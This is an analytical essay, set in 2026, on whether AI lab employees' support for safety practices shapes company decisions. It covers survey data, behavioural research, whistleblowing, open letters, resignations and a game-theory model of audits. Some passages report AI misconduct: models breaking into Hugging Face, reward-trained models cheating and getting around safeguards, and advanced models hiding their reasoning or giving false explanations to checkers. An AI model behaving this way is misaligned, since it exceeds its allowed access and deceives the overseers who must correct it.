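perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

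A lab can measure perplexity during training, before it gives the model any tools, so a limit on it would apply whether or not the lab planned a release. Companies would have to use the same text and count tokens in the same way, or their figures wouldn't be comparable. More fundamentally, perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, which is different from how dangerous it is. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Field and colleagues' interviewees had raised a similar objection to measurable red lines. Pachocki allows for other measurements alongside perplexity, and leaves the first limit to be specified in an industry standard.

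### Did the 2023 scores predict what companies did?

The two scores seem at first to match what happened. Experts only mildly supported treating internal deployment like external deployment, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic ran models internally without safeguards they used for the public. Experts strongly supported pausing, and both companies paused some of their work.

The match between respondents' views and companies' practice is weaker than it first appears. Support for the internal deployment statement was low for this survey, but 78% of those who rated it still agreed. Practice on pausing was also mixed, because Anthropic weakened its promise a few months before it paused anything, and most of the pauses followed failures. Lab staff supported checking internal deployments slightly more than other respondents did, even though their companies neglected it, and supported pausing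 less, even though their companies did it.

These two practices cannot establish a general relation between what experts support and what companies do, even if the more popular one is also the more widely followed. That would happen half the time by chance if support and adoption were unrelated. The two also aren't a random pair from the list of 50, because the events of 2026 prompted the comparison.

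## Why does staff support not decide what a company does?

Lab staff who answered the 2023 survey supported risk assessments, audits and red teaming about as strongly as the other respondents did. Opinions like these change what a company does only if employees act on them and the company responds. Either step can fail even if every respondent was sincere.

### From an opinion to an act

General attitudes are poor predictors of particular acts. Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, reviewed about a hundred studies and found that attitudes predicted behaviour well mainly when researchers had measured both at the same level of detail. They defined an act by its action, target, setting and timing. Someone's opinion of exercise leaves most of these open, so it is a weak predictor of whether she will go swimming next Tuesday.

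For *Variables That Moderate the Attitude-Behavior Relation*, Davidson and Jaccard (1979) asked women about their attitudes at four levels of detail, and later found out which women had used the contraceptive pill over the next two years. A correlation of 0 means that the attitude didn't help predict pill use, and 1 means that it predicted pill use perfectly.

| Attitude towards... | Correlation with using the pill |
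|---|---|
| Birth control | 0.08 |
| Birth control pills | 0.32 |
| Using birth control pills | 0.53 |
| Using birth control pills during the next two years | 0.57 |

The 2023 statements are closer to the top of this table than the bottom. An expert who agrees that labs should commission audits before deploying powerful models has given her opinion of a practice that someone else would carry out at an unspecified time. The matching act for a lab employee might be to tell her manager on Thursday that Monday's launch should wait because the auditors haven't finished. Her survey answer wouldn't help much to predict whether she would do that.

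People often fail to act even on a firm intention. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 47 experiments that strengthened one group's intention to do something and then compared its behaviour with a control group's. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by only 0.36. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the treated groups scored higher than about 75% of the control group on intention but only about 64% on behaviour.

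A change in intention had less effect on people's behaviour when they lacked control over that behaviour, and when others might react to it. Both conditions apply to an employee who wants to delay a launch, because she can't do it alone and her colleagues will notice if she tries. But many of the experiments were about personal habits such as exercise, so the exact figures probably don't apply to labs.

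### From an employee to a company

An ordinary employee who supports auditing her company's model cannot commission the audit herself. Somebody has to choose the auditor, sign the contract, give outsiders access to the model and move the release date, and four different people may well hold these powers.

Schuett and colleagues asked respondents for their gender and sector, but not for their seniority or their role in release decisions. The rating of an executive who approves releases therefore counted the same as that of an analyst who has no part in them. One of the 50 statements, with a mean score of 1.4, recommended that labs publicly explain how they make high-stakes decisions about models, which would help show who makes release decisions.

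At the survey team's workshop in May 2023, participants discussed what might keep labs from adopting good practices. One suggested separating the obstacles to identifying the best practices from the obstacles to getting labs to follow them. The first kind included the lack of criteria for judging audits and capability tests, the lack of an agreed definition of AGI, and disagreement about how soon it might arrive. Participants also pointed out that the field changes quickly while good practices take time to refine. Staff can do a lot about these problems, since writing test criteria requires expertise.

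The obstacles to getting labs to follow good practices were racing between labs, collective action problems, competition law and legal liability. These obstacles would remain even if every employee of every lab supported those practices.

A simple example shows how collective action can defeat a unanimous staff. Suppose two labs are each about to release a model. An audit costs the lab that commissions it 3 units of profit. It is worth 2 units to *each* lab, because a serious accident at either one would turn customers and regulators against both. One lab's result then depends on what the other does:

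| | The other lab audits | The other lab doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| This lab audits | 1 | −1 |
| This lab doesn't | 2 | 0 |

Each lab is better off by 1 unit if it skips the audit, whatever the other lab does. If both skip it, each gets 0, but each would have got 1 if both had audited. Even if every employee at both labs supported audits and was right about their benefits, executives could still have a commercial reason not to commission them.

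The outcome is different if a delay hurts a lab mainly because its rival doesn't delay too. Suppose an audit lowers a lab's payoff by only 1 unit when both labs audit. Each lab then gets 3 if both audit but would get only 2 by skipping its own audit, so a lab that trusts its rival to audit no longer has a reason to skip. This version fits well with the workshop participants' remark that labs might give up profit for safety only if others did so too.

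What staff can achieve depends a great deal on which version is closer to the truth. In the second version, labs mostly need to reassure one another, and employees who talk to friends at rival companies could help. In the first, reassurance is useless unless someone can enforce an agreement. Competition law could complicate either solution, because rivals that agree to delay their products may look like a cartel.

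The workshop's suggestions for making progress relied heavily on people outside the labs. Enforcement was a central theme. Participants proposed that a third party audit labs' compliance with best practices, and thought it could also express concerns more freely. Others wanted binding regulation or greater public awareness to put outside pressure on labs.

### When safety is someone's job

Research on teams whose job is to make AI products safer or fairer suggests that even these employees don't get much authority from their role.

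Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed practitioners who work on responsible AI for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*. Interviewees described unclear accountability, incentives that worked against them, and companies that acted mainly in response to outside pressure. An employee who spots a problem early is badly placed to get such a company to act, because customers and journalists aren't complaining yet.

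For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed technology workers responsible for bringing ethics into product development. They found three main barriers to this work. Companies put product launches ahead of ethical concerns. They rewarded staff for meeting numerical targets, and ethical improvements are hard to measure in numbers. They also reorganised often, which broke up the working relationships these employees relied on. Workers who raised problems therefore took a considerable personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds.

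Both studies mostly concern responsible-AI work in technology companies generally, and they predate the large safety teams of 2026. A lab that tests for biological weapons has a clearer target than a team asked to make a product "ethical", and a published safety framework gives its staff a rule to cite. But labs still face launch dates and reorganisations. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023 and promised 20% of its computing power for safety research. Within a year it had dissolved the team and both of its leaders had left, according to a 2026 Bloomberg column in Mint.

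The column also gives an estimate from Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, which identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That is about 3.4% of the companies' more than 11,000 employees. The companies had declined to give the columnist their own figures.

Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources, so it could easily have missed people who don't describe their work online. But it counted broadly, including safety fellows on temporary contracts and people who took part in programmes that reward outsiders for finding faults.

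OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low, but again gave no alternative. Anthropic said the figure of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" how many people work on reducing risks, and that safety was part of all its key teams' work. OpenAI said it had large and growing safety teams, and Google DeepMind described its own as extensive. xAI didn't reply.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable, since an engineer who builds monitoring into a product may do more for safety than someone with "safety" in her title. But the objection would be much easier to accept if the company published its own count of employees who work on safety. Even if the true total were three times as high, it would be only about one employee in ten.

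In the 2023 survey, nobody disagreed that a "significant fraction" of lab employees should work on safety rather than on making models more capable. The statement didn't specify a fraction, so the result doesn't show whether 3% or 10% is too little. A fair test would also compare the number of safety researchers with the number of capability researchers, leaving out staff who do neither, such as lawyers and salespeople.

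### Speaking up

Employees without authority can still raise concerns with someone who has it. None of the 50 statements in the 2023 survey covered this, though one respondent suggested adding whistleblower protection. Another wanted labs to build a culture that encourages internal criticism and to check whether they were succeeding.

Whistleblowing policies set out whom staff can approach and what protection they will have. The Future of Life Institute reported in its summer 2025 index that, of the companies it graded, only OpenAI had published its full policy. OpenAI did so after journalists revealed that departing staff had to accept strict limits on criticising the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. It later dropped those terms.

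California's SB 53 also protects lab employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't retaliate against them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, and large developers must provide a way to report such dangers anonymously within the company. Because the protection depends on the employee's job, an engineer on another team who finds the same problem may have to rely on general whistleblower law.

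Policies and laws do not show whether employees speak up or what happens when they do. To find out, AIWI worked with Coventry University to design a survey of staff at six labs. The questions cover what concerns staff know of, what stops people from raising them, which channels they can use, and how companies evaluate the concerns they receive. As of June 2026, AIWI was promising a report but had no results on its survey page.

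The results will need careful reading when they appear. Any employee of the six labs can take part, and people who have had a bad experience are more likely to do so. All the questions are optional, including the one about the respondent's employer, so there may be too few answers to describe any single company. AIWI also says it won't rank companies.

The survey's privacy terms may also put off some of the people AIWI most wants to hear from. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" on the survey page, but in its answers to common questions it mentions monitoring metadata on how people complete the survey, to catch impostors. AIWI may mean two different kinds of data, but a nervous employee with valuable equity might leave without checking.

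In October 2026, Mousicos reported on a survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing agency, in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. 54% said they had done so more than once. 42% gave fear of being blacklisted in the industry as a reason for their silence, and 40% gave fear of losing equity.

The question behind the headline "82% of AI Workers Stay Quiet on Safety" covered concerns about safety, capability *or* accuracy, so someone who once let a colleague exaggerate a product's accuracy in a sales meeting would count. It also covered a person's whole time in such meetings, and the two percentages imply that 28% of respondents had kept quiet exactly once.

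The 82% deserves no weight as an estimate for AI workers, let alone lab staff, unless the agency's sample and recruitment methods support it. "AI worker" could mean a researcher at OpenAI or someone who adds a chatbot to a shop's website. Recruitment could matter just as much. If people who had kept quiet were four times as likely to answer as people who hadn't, a true rate of 53% would produce a survey result of 82%.

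Some of the respondents' fears are at least plausible. Under OpenAI's old exit terms, an employee's equity could depend on her silence, and Ali and colleagues' interviewees described similar personal risks. This makes it likely that some lab staff keep quiet, but we can't tell from it whether few or most do.

### What the July letter asked for

Staff can speak up together by signing a public letter. One such letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared in July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Its signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, some of Anthropic's cofounders, and vice presidents at Meta and Google, according to Gold in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

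That headline is stronger than the letter. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They warned of a "real risk" that AI capabilities would outrun people's ability to understand or control them, and concluded that society "may need the option to buy time".

"May need" commits a signatory to very little, and "option" commits them to even less, so many people with different views could sign this statement. An employee who wanted to stop training immediately could see it as a start. Another who thought a slowdown would probably never be necessary could still want a working way to slow down.

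The letter was also easier to sign because its request was addressed to the government. An employee could support it without asking her own employer to delay a model, hire an auditor or give up revenue. A letter asking each signatory's company to pause its largest training run that week would have been a better test of how much staff were willing to give up, and would presumably have attracted fewer names.

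The number of signatures cannot replace a poll either. If all 1,171 signatories had worked at the four labs that Glass.ai studied, they would have made up about 11% of the estimated workforce. Some worked elsewhere, including at Meta, so the real share at those labs was lower. The views of the remaining staff, roughly nine-tenths of the workforce, are unknown. Employees also influence one another's decisions to sign, because someone who sees her chief scientist's name on a letter has less reason to worry about adding her own.

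Concern seems to have extended beyond the safety teams. Even if all 373 people Glass.ai identified had signed, they would have made up less than a third of the signatures. Some of the other signatories would have been safety staff whom Glass.ai missed or who worked at other companies, but probably not all.

John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who later started the lab Thinking Machines, may have best explained the letter's purpose when he wrote beside his signature that it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Common knowledge means that people know something, know that others know it, and so on. In the second version of the audit example, common knowledge is valuable in itself, because a lab that knows its rivals also want to slow down has less to fear from doing so. Schulman also wanted labs to begin designing coordination mechanisms before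 the government got involved.

OpenAI told CNN that it agreed with potentially pacing AI development and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government alongside other labs. Anthropic welcomed the "broad agreement" on the need for tools to slow development. Meta declined to comment, and Google didn't immediately respond. OpenAI and Anthropic could easily be supportive because some of their own leaders had signed the letter and it didn't require either company to do anything.

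### Resignations and organising

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned on 8 September and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". According to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), a New York Times report based partly on interviews with a dozen employees, one colleague wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public", and his colleagues thought he had only made public what they had been telling one another.

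Others had left before Coxon that year. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February, writing that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and warned that it was designing its models to hold users' attention at the expense of their welfare. Sharma's comment resembles what Webb and Sheeran found in their experiments, though he was describing an organisation where he had worked.

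An unusual number of people spoke up in September while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Julie Steele of OpenAI said companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind said he was worried that AI would kill us all. Six of the employees interviewed said some workers were urging top executives to pause development until there were proper safeguards.

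Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". She encouraged people to think about how they could use their leverage if they stayed. Employees who resign give up that leverage, because they can no longer object in meetings or refuse to work on a project, and the company can replace them with people who are less worried. Resigning may still be right for someone who has tried everything else, and Coxon's departure attracted attention that internal messages had not.

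It's hard to say how many employees felt this way. The reporters interviewed people who were willing to talk, and the staff who posted in public were probably among the most worried. Some employees joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed, so the same people may appear in several of these efforts.

The report describes almost the same obstacles that the workshop had listed three years earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic both planned to sell shares to the public within a year. Two people with knowledge of the matter said the companies feared that agreeing with each other to slow down could break competition law. Chinese companies had also produced competitive models. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that getting companies and countries to slow down could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear treaties.

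Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that week that the company was willing to slow down *alongside rival labs*, according to two people who attended the meeting. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until there were widely recognised safety standards. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay in favour of improving models more slowly. Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the idea.

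So by mid-September executives and outspoken employees agreed on a good deal, but they differed over whether a company should slow down if its rivals didn't. An employee who wants her company to pause regardless may think Altman's condition gives every lab an excuse to wait for the others. His defenders could reply that a lab that pauses alone loses its influence and leaves the field to less careful competitors. The workshop had listed that belief among the incentives to race, and it's difficult to test unless a lab stops.

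### When staff pressure has worked

Technology workers have sometimes forced a company to act. In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI under a contract called Project Maven. Gizmodo reported that nearly 4,000 employees signed a petition against it and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google told staff at a meeting that it wouldn't renew the contract. Diane Greene, who ran its cloud business, reportedly said there that the backlash had been terrible for the company, so the link between the protest and the decision is unusually clear.

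The petitioners made up only about 5% of the workforce of Google's parent company, possibly a smaller share than signed the July letter at the leading labs. But they asked for one specific thing that Google could do alone. The contract was small by Google's standards, so giving it up cost little.

OpenAI's staff won a much bigger victory in November 2023, after the board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. He was back within days. The threat was credible because the company could hardly have survived their departure, and staff also had money at stake in a planned sale of their shares.

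This case suggests that giving staff more power would not necessarily make a company more cautious. The employees weren't asking for a safety measure, and the board they defeated had the formal power to overrule OpenAI's commercial interests. Many employees may also have cared about safety but thought the board had behaved badly. Workers' opinions of audits are one of many things that determine how they use their leverage.

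No decision in 2026 can be traced to staff as clearly. Amodei's essay appeared four days after Coxon resigned, and employees had been urging executives to slow down, so staff pressure may have affected its timing or tone. But OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some work in August, and attributed those pauses to security incidents and new evidence of what their models could do. Executives had read the same incident reports as their staff and could have reached the same conclusions on their own.

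Staff are also hard to separate from management when the people calling for caution include a chief scientist and several founders. If a company slows down after its own leaders sign a letter, it would be odd to call that a concession to employees. Minutes of the meetings where executives made these decisions, or accounts from people who were there, would help, but companies rarely publish either.

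Staff may have had more effect on politicians than on their companies. Congressman Ro Khanna called the September statements a wake-up call for Congress and proposed a new regulatory agency, and members of Congress from both parties called for investigations. In the first version of the audit example, persuading politicians is more promising, because a law that binds every lab removes the advantage of skipping an audit.

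By November, people inside the labs were now arguing about models they hadn't released. Some of the employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would put profit before safety, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Their two main technical worries were that models trained with rewards can learn to cheat for a higher score, even by getting around safeguards, and that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or give false explanations that satisfy the people checking them.

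Anthropic replied that it might slow or hold back releases even when this was costly. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could delay releases. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, Anthropic's stated reason for delaying the training of a recent model was stronger security, not pressure from staff.
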